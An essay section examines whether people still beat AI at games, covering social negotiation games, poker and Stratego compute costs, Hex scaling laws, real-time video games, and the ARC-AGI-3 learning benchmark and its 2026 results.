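In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), general-purpose language models played the full game. OpenAI's o3 usually built a large army, yet the other models still rated their relations with it as fairly good. So players don't automatically unite against a leader, at least when they are language models. People may notice the threat sooner.

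In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues studied both language models and human players in much simpler two-player games. The models did particularly well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains in the short run by betraying the other. They did worse when the players had to coordinate. Cicero's designers dealt with a similar problem by having it predict human behaviour.

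### Would people unite against the machine?

People would most plausibly stay competitive with AI in social games by forming coalitions. Even an AI with perfect tactics can lose to six opponents who attack together, and better training can't change that. But the tests gave people little chance to form coalitions.

| Game | AI players | What people knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy without messages | 1 of 7 | An AI was in the game | Diplodocus-High averaged 27% of the points |
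| Diplomacy, online league | 1 of 7 | Nothing about these games | Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points |
| Diplomacy, later study | 3 to 5 of 7 | AI was in the game | Cicero won 20 of 24 |
| Mafia | 1 of 7 to 12 | An AI was in the game | AI won about as often as people |
| Avalon | 3 of 6 | Nothing | GRAIL's side won 10 of 15 |
| So Long Sucker | 3 of 4 | They were playing against AI | People won 88.4% |

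In the later Diplomacy study, people could often tell which players were machines, and they lied to those players more. But each game had at most four people, and usually more copies of Cicero than people. Nobody has published a test in which six strong players knew from the start which country the machine controlled.

Even people who know they are playing against a machine might not hold a coalition together against it, because each member can gain by leaving at the right moment, and the machine can offer to help. People also have to recognise the danger. Zijlstra says that Diplodocus, when playing Germany, often built ships early and left its border with France weakly defended. The strategy was very effective, because most French players thought a German fleet was no threat and didn't attack.

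All the conversations in these experiments were in text. People may negotiate better face to face, where they can hear hesitation and watch who is talking to whom, but none of these studies tested that. The text results give little reason to think that people are good at spotting lies, but they suggest that people are better than Cicero at winning each other's cooperation. Meeting in person might increase that advantage, especially if the machine were the only player without a face.

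## How much of the machine's advantage comes from data and computation?

People have done best at games that few researchers work on, such as bridge, and against models that nobody had trained for the game, as in So Long Sucker. This suggests that people may lead only where nobody has yet applied enough data, computation or effort, and not because some kinds of game protect them. On this view, a program that practises long enough and calculates fast enough will beat people at any game.

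Richard Sutton made a general version of this argument in his essay "The Bitter Lesson", which Brown (2026) quotes in the lecture slides *RL for LLMs*. Sutton wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective," and named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

More computation doesn't always increase a machine's advantage over people. No computer can beat a careful person at tic-tac-toe, and a faster computer wouldn't win much more at backgammon, since the best programs already play almost perfectly. The effect of more computation is worth testing on games in which the best people are still far from perfect play.

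### What the programs cost

None of the five programs below trained on human games. A core-hour is one processor core running for an hour. GPUs and TPUs are chips suited to training neural networks.

| Program | Training | Training cost | Self-play games | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus (two-player poker) | 15 million core-hours | About $170,000 | – | 1,400 cores |
| Pluribus (six-player poker) | 12,400 core-hours | $144 | – | 28 cores |
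| DeepNash (Stratego) | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2 to 3 months | $3 million to $4.5 million | 5.5 billion | Network only, no search |
| Ataraxos (Stratego) | 16 GPUs for 7 days, then 4 for 4 days | Under $8,000 | 163 million | 1 GPU |
| Generals.io agent | 4 GPUs for 7 days | About $2,000 | About 55 million | Laptop without a GPU |

The core counts come from Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019). The Libratus and Generals.io costs are estimates. The first uses Pluribus's price of about 1.2 cents per core-hour, and the second uses the hourly cost of Ataraxos's GPUs. The Generals.io agent trained on about 40 billion turns, or roughly 55 million games at the average of about 730 turns a game that Straka and colleagues report. The poker programs explore many alternatives within each simulated hand, so their hands aren't comparable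 with ordinary games, and the table gives no game counts for them.

These programs had far more practice than any person could get. Someone who played ten games of Stratego a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. Ataraxos played about 900 times as many, and DeepNash about 30,000 times as many.

The hardware used during play has shrunk. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports that Deep Blue used 480 custom chips against Kasparov and AlphaGo used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs against Lee Sedol. The Generals.io agent beat the best human players while running on an ordinary laptop.

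The training costs leave out salaries and failed attempts. Straka and colleagues list about 3,550 GPU-hours for their published experiments and final agent together. The final run took 672 of those hours, or 19 percent.

### The more expensive Stratego program was weaker

More computation does not guarantee stronger play in Stratego. Sokota and colleagues calculate that Ataraxos's main training run cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's and used 1/30 as many games. Yet Ataraxos beat Niemeijer 15–1 with four draws, while DeepNash lost to most of the top players it met in 2023.

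Their estimate of DeepNash's cost is rough because it relies on 2025 prices and one DeepNash researcher's memory of how long the training took. The number of games is more certain, because Perolat and colleagues list 7.21 million training steps of 768 games each, or about 5.5 billion games. Even if the cost estimate were ten times too high, DeepNash would still have been much more expensive.

Some of the saving came from faster software, but Ataraxos also learned more from each game. One reason is that it trained only on moves that turned out much better or worse than expected. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and, to the researchers' surprise, improved the final result. When Straka and colleagues tried the same idea in Generals.io, the agents that skipped uninformative moves were 150 to 250 Elo points stronger after 24 hours than those that used every move.

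The computation needed for poker fell just as sharply. Pluribus used about 1/1,200 as much for training as Libratus did, although it faced five opponents instead of one. Its search could stop before the end of the hand, so it needed a detailed stored strategy only for the first betting round. "I don't think anybody thought it would be that cheap," Noam Brown said in Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six*. The two programs played different forms of poker, so the ratio is only a loose measure of progress.

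But computation can replace some human ingenuity, as Sutton would expect. Straka and colleagues trained some agents with extra rewards for having more land and soldiers than the opponent, and others only on wins and losses. The agents with the extra rewards were about 150 Elo points ahead after a day of training, but only about 90 ahead after two. The trend is uncertain because there were only four pairs of agents, two of which ended level. The final agent, which had about ten times as much training, became superhuman without the extra rewards.

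Stratego is therefore a counterexample to the claim that enough money will produce a program that beats people, whatever the method. It fits the weaker claim that people lose their advantage once someone finds a method that uses computation well. Ataraxos's designers could also learn from DeepNash's published results, so some of DeepMind's spending may have helped them.

### What does ten times as much computation buy?

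The most precise measurements come from Hex, a board game with no chance or hidden information. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect their own two sides. Researchers can make the game harder by enlarging the board.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 neural networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Networks with very little training played no better than chance. Above a threshold, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points to the networks' strength, until they played perfectly.

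In the rising part of the curve, the rating gap between two programs that use amounts C₁ and C₂ of computation is therefore about

d = 500 × log₁₀(C₁ / C₂).

A program trained with twice as much computation as its opponent is rated 150 Elo points higher. By the Elo formula, it should score about 70 percent, which Jones describes as winning roughly two-thirds of the time. To score 90 percent, it needs about six times as much computation.

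Jones compares this with a simple game in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player who draws twice as many numbers as the opponent wins two-thirds of the time. Perhaps computation gives a program a pool of possible strategies, and the program with the better pool usually wins. Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence.

Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. Perfect play on a 9 × 9 board took a little under three hours on one consumer graphics card. If the pattern continued, a 13 × 13 board would take 7⁴, or about 2,400, times as long, roughly 300 days on the same card, though a program doesn't have to play perfectly to beat people.

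Training can also replace search. On the 9 × 9 board, a program with ten times as much training needed only about one-fifteenth as much search during play to be equally strong. Jones had expected search to take much less computation than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's later explanation was that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the program for all of them.

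*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that playing strength also rises predictably with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, which involve no chance or hidden information.

The timing of computers' success at Hex also supports the counterargument. Jones notes that computers surpassed people on large boards only in 2020, four years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, even though Hex has simpler rules than Go and no hidden information. Researchers had worked on Hex for years, but it never attracted a project on the scale of AlphaGo.

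### Does this carry over to hidden information?

The Hex formula carries over to Stratego only in part. If it held there, spending 500 times as much would have made DeepNash about 1,350 Elo points stronger than Ataraxos. The comparison is crude, since the two programs used different methods and randomised play can compress Stratego ratings. But it shows that a rule measured with one method can fail badly when the method changes.

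More computation can also be useless if the method is wrong for the game. In an example from Brown and Sandholm, a chess-style search finds that rock, paper and scissors are all worth zero, so it may settle on always playing rock, and a faster computer would only reach the same answer sooner.

A suitable search method makes poker programs much stronger. In his slides, Brown recalls that teams in the yearly competition between poker programs had been building ever larger models, and his team's 2015 program still lost to professionals. Two years later, Libratus was roughly level with the previous best program without search and beat it by 63 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) a hand with search. That earlier program had beaten its two closest rivals by only 12 and 24 mbb.

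The full gain from search was about 71 mbb a hand, though this probably overstates its importance. Brown and Sandholm also tested Libratus's stored strategy without search after removing actions that it chose very rarely. This version beat the previous best program by 18 ± 21 mbb a hand, and search added about 45 mbb to that.

Ataraxos gained less from search. A search of about a quarter of a second on one GPU raised the network's rating by 74 points. A search about five times as long added another 49 points, but the margins of error for the two searches overlap. At Jones's rate, five times as much search in Hex would add about 300 points.

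Sokota and colleagues say the gain is limited partly because their search improves the network's strategy only once, so extra time mostly makes that one improvement more accurate. A search that could keep improving the strategy might benefit more from computation. In dou dizhu, the network without search beat the older program PerfectDou by 0.152 points a deal, and search raised the margin to 0.199.

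Hidden information also makes strength harder to measure. Jones points out that Elo ratings assume that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C. That assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors. More training may therefore raise a program's rating against familiar opponents without fixing a weakness that a new opponent could exploit. This can happen in games with perfect information too, as KataGo's losses to Pelrine showed.

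### StarCraft II and Dota 2

Between December 2018 and April 2019, AI companies beat top professionals at two popular video games, StarCraft II and Dota 2. The companies later turned most of their attention elsewhere. In StarCraft II, players gather resources and command armies in real time, and they see only the areas near their own units. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map, and each player controls one character, called a hero.

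*Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) reports that DeepMind's AlphaStar won ten games of StarCraft II against two professionals and lost one. If the two sides were equally strong, the program would do at least that well about 0.6 percent of the time. All the games used the same map, and both sides played the same faction, one of three in the game. In the game it lost, AlphaStar had to move its view around the map as a person does, while earlier versions could see everything near their units at once.

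The humans' unfamiliarity with the machine also helped it. Dario Wünsch, one of the two professionals, said it was very difficult to play an opponent "that you have no previous experience with." The two had little chance to adapt in eleven games. Mithraaaa, by contrast, played 256 games against the Generals.io agent and still won only 26 percent.

OpenAI Five, a program for Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019, after about ten months of training. The teams could choose from only 17 heroes, while the full game had more than 100. Fortune reported that training used more than 128,000 processor cores at a time, but the same article overstates Pluribus's training by a factor of about ten.

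Brown and Sandholm wrote later that year that people had learned to beat both programs with experience. They suggested that neither program's training method was guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. However, they gave no match records. In a public trial that April, OpenAI Five won more than 99 percent of its games, mostly against players far below professional level, though some teams did find ways to beat it.

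These results don't show whether more training would have closed the gaps, or whether the programs could have handled the full games. The programs also date from 2018 and 2019, so the results don't show whether people are still ahead at StarCraft II or Dota 2.

Training methods have become simpler since then. AlphaStar trained in a league that included programs built to exploit its weaknesses. OpenAI Five trained partly against its own past versions, and its designers added rewards for useful steps during the game. The Generals.io agent used neither approach. But Generals.io is a much lighter game that researchers can simulate very quickly, so the agent's success doesn't prove that the same methods would work for StarCraft II.

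### How reaction speed confuses the comparison

The result of a real-time game depends on both how good a player's plan is and how well the player carries it out. If a person and a program choose equally good moves, but the program responds faster and never presses the wrong key, the program will win most of the fights. A spectator may mistake its speed and accuracy for better strategy.

The designers of both programs limited this advantage. AlphaStar took about 350 milliseconds on average to respond, and OpenAI Five about 200, which is close to a quick human reaction. These limits help but don't make the two sides equal, because a program with a normal average speed can still issue many precise commands during the few seconds that decide a battle, when a person's clicks become less accurate.

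Generals.io is fairer in this respect because each player can make only one move every half second. The machine still has some advantage, because after the first turn the agent never needed more than a tenth of that time, while a person has to see the board, decide and press a key.

Another program, Human.exe, follows hand-written rules and plays at the same pace as the learned agent without getting tired. It lost to the agent 13–0, and its rating never rose above 77 in those games, while the two best humans reached 106 and 109. So speed alone was not enough to beat the best people, and the agent must also have made better decisions than Human.exe.

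We still can't tell how much speed added to those decisions. A direct test would be to give both sides five seconds a turn and see whether the agent wins less often. Speed matters much less in Stratego and poker, where people usually have time to think before each move.

### What computation needs before it can help

A program can practise millions of times only if a computer can run the game quickly. An earlier simulator for Generals.io ran at about 3,500 turns a second. At that speed, the agent's 40 billion training turns would have taken more than four months. The new simulator can reach 42.8 million turns a second on one GPU, which would cover the same number of turns in about 16 minutes. Training still took a week because the agent's network had to choose the moves and learn from them. Sokota and colleagues also wrote a fast simulator for Ataraxos, and they expect their methods to work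 for problems that can be simulated quickly and accurately.

The simulator's accuracy matters because a program will learn whatever game the simulator runs. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked human games through their simulator and compared its board with the real game's after every turn. The boards matched on every square through about 3.9 million turns.

The program also needs a clear goal that it can reach early in training. Generals.io has an obvious winner, but two players moving at random almost never capture each other's base. So the researchers started with the bases only two to six steps apart. Whenever the agent won 60 percent of its games against a random player, they moved the bases farther apart, until the distance was 17 to 28 steps.

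Self-play may not be enough in games where a player has to understand people. The Diplomacy program Cicero also needed records of human games and conversations, and researchers can't produce more of those by running a simulator faster.

### What would refute the counterargument?

The counterargument could become impossible to disprove, because its supporters can explain any human win by saying that nobody has spent enough on data and computation yet. To test it, researchers would need to set a budget and the conditions in advance.

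One failed project, even a large one, is weak evidence that machines can't beat the best people at a game. As of 2023, a project costing millions of dollars had not produced a program that could beat the best Stratego players, even though the game had a clear score and a computer could simulate it. Two years later, a much cheaper program beat them.

Stronger evidence would come from a game that leaves plenty of room for skill and has a fast simulator and a clear score. Several teams would have to try different methods and increase their computation a hundredfold or more. If their programs all stopped improving while still losing to the best humans over hundreds of even games, the counterargument would be much weaker. In Jones's experiments, the best programs stopped improving only when they reached perfect play.

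No one has run such a test on any of the games where people have done well. Bridge would be a good candidate, since a computer can deal and score hands very quickly and the best pairs are easy to identify. But a program would have to explain its bids honestly to human opponents, which self-play alone doesn't teach it to do. If several well-funded teams solved that problem and their programs still lost to expert pairs, that would be the best evidence yet that people have an advantage computation can't easily remove.

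## Do people still do better at games the machine has not practised?

Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself before it beat Niemeijer. Most people who pick up a new video game understand the controls and the goal within an hour. A machine can play better than people after unlimited practice and still learn more slowly than they do.

Julian Togelius and his colleagues argued in 2026 that people are still far ahead at learning. Their proposed test uses the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store and allows a machine no more practice than a person would need. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* puts that limit at perhaps tens of hours, without mass simulation. Under that limit, nearly all the purpose-built systems that beat champions would fail before learning the basics.

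### The case for human learners

Popular Science reports that a program trained to seek out new situations may need four million keyboard actions, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game. People usually work out even completely new mechanics in under 10 hours. The comparison is loose because people can work out a game's mechanics without finishing it.

Comparing hours also leaves out most of the difference in experience. The program took four million actions in 37 hours, or 30 a second. A person who pressed two keys a second for ten hours would take 72,000 actions, so the program had more than 50 times as much experience to learn from.

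According to NYU Tandon, a trained program can also fail when the colours on the screen change or a few objects are moved. Programs that search through possible moves instead of relying on training handle changes better, but they need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which few modern video games provide.

Language models need neither, but Togelius found that they played badly too. He updated a seven-year-old game benchmark to test them, and said in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." When language models do succeed at a well-known game, they often depend on game-specific software to read the screen or track progress.

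Togelius and his colleagues attribute the human lead partly to how designers make games. Good games are "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense," and players have spent years handling real objects before seeing them on a screen. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) examined how people approached 121 unfamiliar games, including how they judged games they had not yet played. Their judgements were far from random. The researchers suggest that beginners do a much smaller version of the calculations that game programs use.

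So no game is entirely new to a person, or to a language model trained on a great deal of text about games. A test of learning speed therefore also measures how well earlier experience or training has prepared each of them.

### Two early tests with opposite results

*AI GameStore* (2026) came close to the test that Togelius proposed. It compared people with leading general-purpose models on 100 games created for the study, based on the App Store and Steam charts. In February 2026 the best models scored less than 10 percent of the human average on most of the games.

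*Game-TARS* (2025) had reported nearly the reverse. Its model came close to human players or beat them on most of the 3D browser games in one test. It had not trained on those games, but it had trained on many other video games, whereas the models in the other test were mostly built for different work.

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, an agent for 3D games that uses the company's Gemini model, can play some games it was not trained on. It already existed when Togelius and his colleagues wrote that researchers were "not even seriously attempting" general game playing, so their claim was too strong. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) described partnerships with game studios to build a growing collection of games for such agents.

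### A test made of small games with no instructions

The most detailed comparison of learning speed comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 and describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys and sometimes click on a square. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and each has several levels that build on what the player learned earlier.

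The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half for testing companies' models and half for a competition. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics, so a developer can't prepare for them just by studying the public ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs, including those spent finding out what the keys do. For each level,

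level score = (h / a)²

where a is the model's number of actions and h is the median number among the people who finished that level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the median person gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. An unfinished level scores zero, later levels count for more, and a cap limits the reward for beating the human figure.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4, GPT-5.4 0.2 and Grok 4.20 0.1. To save money, the testers stopped a model on any level once it had used five times the human number of actions. If each game had five levels, a model that finished only the first level of every game, just within that limit, would score about 0.3 percent. The first level is a deliberately easy tutorial, so the leading models of early 2026 made very little progress.

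### What "100 percent solvable by humans" means

About 500 members of the public tested the games before launch. They were paid for 90-minute sessions and tried about nine games in each, or about ten minutes a game. The foundation kept a game if at least two of about ten testers finished every level, so its claim that people can solve all of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that five or more testers usually finished every level.

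People who gave up on a level don't affect its human figure. The forum user momom2, who read the whole paper, called the contrast between 100 percent for humans and under 1 percent for AI "basically p-hacking," meaning that the designers chose their measures to get a striking result. The complaint about the 100 percent is fair, because a randomly chosen person would often fail to finish a game. But it doesn't explain the gap at launch, when at least two people in ten could finish games that the models could hardly begin.

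### Six months later

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 4 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 4 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 4 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The July score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The rise was sudden, as newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic still scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent in the spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score in November.

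A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it remembers. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies. OpenAI's version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same change for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one of the public games, in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level.

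Memory seems to matter more than long deliberation. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard harness. Constantin also objects to a widely quoted comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, because the second figure comes from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent.

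The higher score is probably fairer for a comparison with people. Human players don't immediately forget why they made a move, and OpenAI's harness gives the model no information about the games. ARC Prize reports both scores. It thinks a truly general system should manage with the standard harness, and using that harness also lets ARC Prize compare companies' models under identical conditions.

### Fewer moves than the median person

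With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. It found that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it has learned how a game works.

Astra did this partly by writing itself compact notes. In one game it recorded the lengths of several moving parts, the screen coordinates of the controls that changed them, and the order in which to use them. In a separate test it could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, not even a scratch pad, so only Astra's results without code are comparable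 with theirs.

These results put Astra ahead of the median person who finished a level. Since that median leaves out everyone who gave up, Astra's lead over the average tester was even larger. But ARC Prize didn't select its testers for skill at puzzles, and only about ten people tried each game. We can't tell from these results whether Astra learns faster than the best human puzzle solvers, so they don't show that it is superhuman in the sense that Ataraxos is.

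Counting only actions also leaves out the cost of computation. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. People therefore learned the games much more cheaply in September, though that may not last. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an openly available model that ran on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. It kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses for each game, and was not trained on the test games.

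### Had the models practised after all?

A company can train a model on thousands of games similar to the private ones it has never seen. The Decoder notes that Anthropic didn't explain the jump in July, and names targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes. The foundation had worried about this kind of training from the start, because it thinks the same happened with its earlier puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on those puzzles, the model used their standard numbering of colours, which nobody had given it.

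If the models trained on lookalike games, their scores partly measure practice with the genre. That would make the scores weaker evidence of general intelligence, but it wouldn't make the contest with people unfair, because many of the human testers had presumably played video games for years.

Part of the original human lead may have come from eyesight. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games as short strings of text, keeping as much of their logic as possible, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of steps. The text versions were approximate, because some of the puzzles depend on space and shape.

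The foundation had concluded that perception was not holding the models back. Its main example was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored zero on a version of one game without a specially designed harness and 97 percent with it. In another game, the model scored zero both with and without the harness. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a good harness may help a model work around weak vision in some games, and the text versions removed the need to do so.

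*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded what people said aloud while they played ARC-AGI-3, to trace how they discovered the rules. It recommends that future tests include games that contradict familiar expectations. In such games, a person's years of experience with objects would help less and might even mislead them.

### What small puzzles leave untested

ARC-AGI-3's results seriously weaken the claim that a language model is almost certain to fail at a game it hasn't seen. But its games have no opponent and no chance element, and most people who finish one do so within minutes. The results don't show whether a model could learn a large commercial game in tens of hours, when it might have to react in real time and remember something from several sessions earlier.

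The same caution applies to the low scores in *AI GameStore*, which date from February. Models scored under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 that spring, but their successors scored above 60 percent by September, so the February scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, called Astra impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) said the key question was how robustly it can model new situations, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

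In a private wager, the programmer vjeux offered $10,000 for an AI that could beat Gambonanza, a game sold on Steam, by itself and with no prior knowledge of it. He had beaten it in about two hours the first time he played. This might be a more demanding test because the model would have to read an ordinary game screen, learn how the game works and plan with incomplete information, in a game that nobody designed as an AI test.

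### Well-known games without special training

A general-purpose model can also play a famous game it wasn't built for. This tests something different again, because the model has probably read the rules and a lot of strategy advice. For example, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 game for which players have written many guides.

In Google's Game Arena, general-purpose models play chess and poker against one another, so the standings show which model is better but not how any of them would do against a person. Results also depend on the tools a model can use. If a model free to run code installed Stockfish and copied its moves, we would learn very little about the model from the result.

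Tools also complicate the best-known recent example. Balatro is a single-player card game in which the player scores points by forming poker hands and collects "jokers" that change the scoring. In September 2026 Jacopo Attolini, who works in the AI industry, presented a bot that used GPT-6 Astra to play it. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake*, the bot had numerical tools written in Python. It won with the Black Deck at Gold Stake, widely considered the hardest combination. This combination leaves the player with fewer hands in each round and less money to spend, and a good start depends heavily on luck.

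Attolini first said that the bot beat the game "reliably," then withdrew the word and said "repeatedly." The difference matters in a game with this much luck. A bot that won one attempt in ten would win about five times in 50 attempts, which is repeatedly but not reliably. We can't estimate the bot's strength without knowing how many attempts it made, and no humans played for comparison. A fair test would give the bot and several experts the same sequences of random cards, allow the experts a calculator, and count how often each of them won.

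### When the cards keep changing

Trading-card games seem especially likely to keep people competitive. Each player builds a deck in advance from a large pool of cards, shuffles it and holds a hidden hand, so the games combine chance and hidden information. The publisher also releases new cards several times a year, many with their own rules printed on them. Even after a program has practised for millions of games, the best decks may stop working, or its opponent may have a card that never appeared in its practice games.

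The hidden hand is a manageable problem by itself. A Pokémon player starts with seven cards from a deck of 60, which gives at most about 386 million possible hands. That is far more than the 1,326 starting hands in hold'em but far fewer than Stratego's 10^33 arrangements. The opponent's choice of deck adds a lot of uncertainty at first, though most strong players choose from a fairly small number of successful designs.

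On June 16, 2026, The Pokémon Company and two Japanese partners, Matsuo Institute and HEROZ, opened a contest for programs that play the Pokémon card game in its main tournament format. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA s'attaque au jeu de cartes* (2026) reports $300,000 in prizes, a simulation phase until mid-August and a final in Tokyo in September. Clubic argues that hidden information and chance make the game harder for AI than chess. They may make a program harder to write, but poker has both, and purpose-built systems have beaten professionals at it since 2017.

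A contest between programs also can't show whether people are still ahead. That would require the best entries to play human champions over enough games to average out the luck of the shuffle, then again soon after a new set of cards came out. The second match would be more interesting because champions can read a new card and immediately start thinking about how to use it, while a program that knows each card only from practice has to start practising again.

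Even then, the human advantage might be brief. Training Ataraxos took 11 days and cost under $8,000. If someone could train a Pokémon program as quickly and cheaply, people would have a week or two after each release before it caught up, plus the time it took to add the new cards to the simulator. A language model might need less time, because it can read the text on the cards as a person does.

### How long has a lead in learning lasted?

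ARC's three tests give a rough answer, although the first two use static puzzles rather than games. The first test came out in 2019. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the first test's private puzzles, and the best competition score was only 53.5 percent in 2024. The second test came out in March 2025, and that year's winning score was 24 percent. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved about 90 percent of it. Astra scored 99.9 percent on the third test, ARC-AGI-3, less than six months after it launched.

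The human lead lasted more than five years on the first test, at most about 16 months on the second and under six months on the third. The tests weren't equally hard and all came from one organisation, so we can't assume the pattern will hold for the next one. By the time the later tests came out, companies were also already competing for high ARC scores and had much stronger models to start from.

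People have often kept their lead much longer at games that programs could practise without limit. Programs took until 2016 to beat a top professional at Go and until 2025 to beat the best Stratego player, and none seems to have beaten expert pairs at the full game of bridge. People have lost such leads one game at a time, because each program learned only its own game or a few related ones. But Astra went from one unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 puzzle to the next without retraining, so people lost their lead on dozens of games at once.

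The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether a system can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. People may well start ahead again, but the record so far gives little reason to expect their lead to last for years once the leading companies start working on the test.
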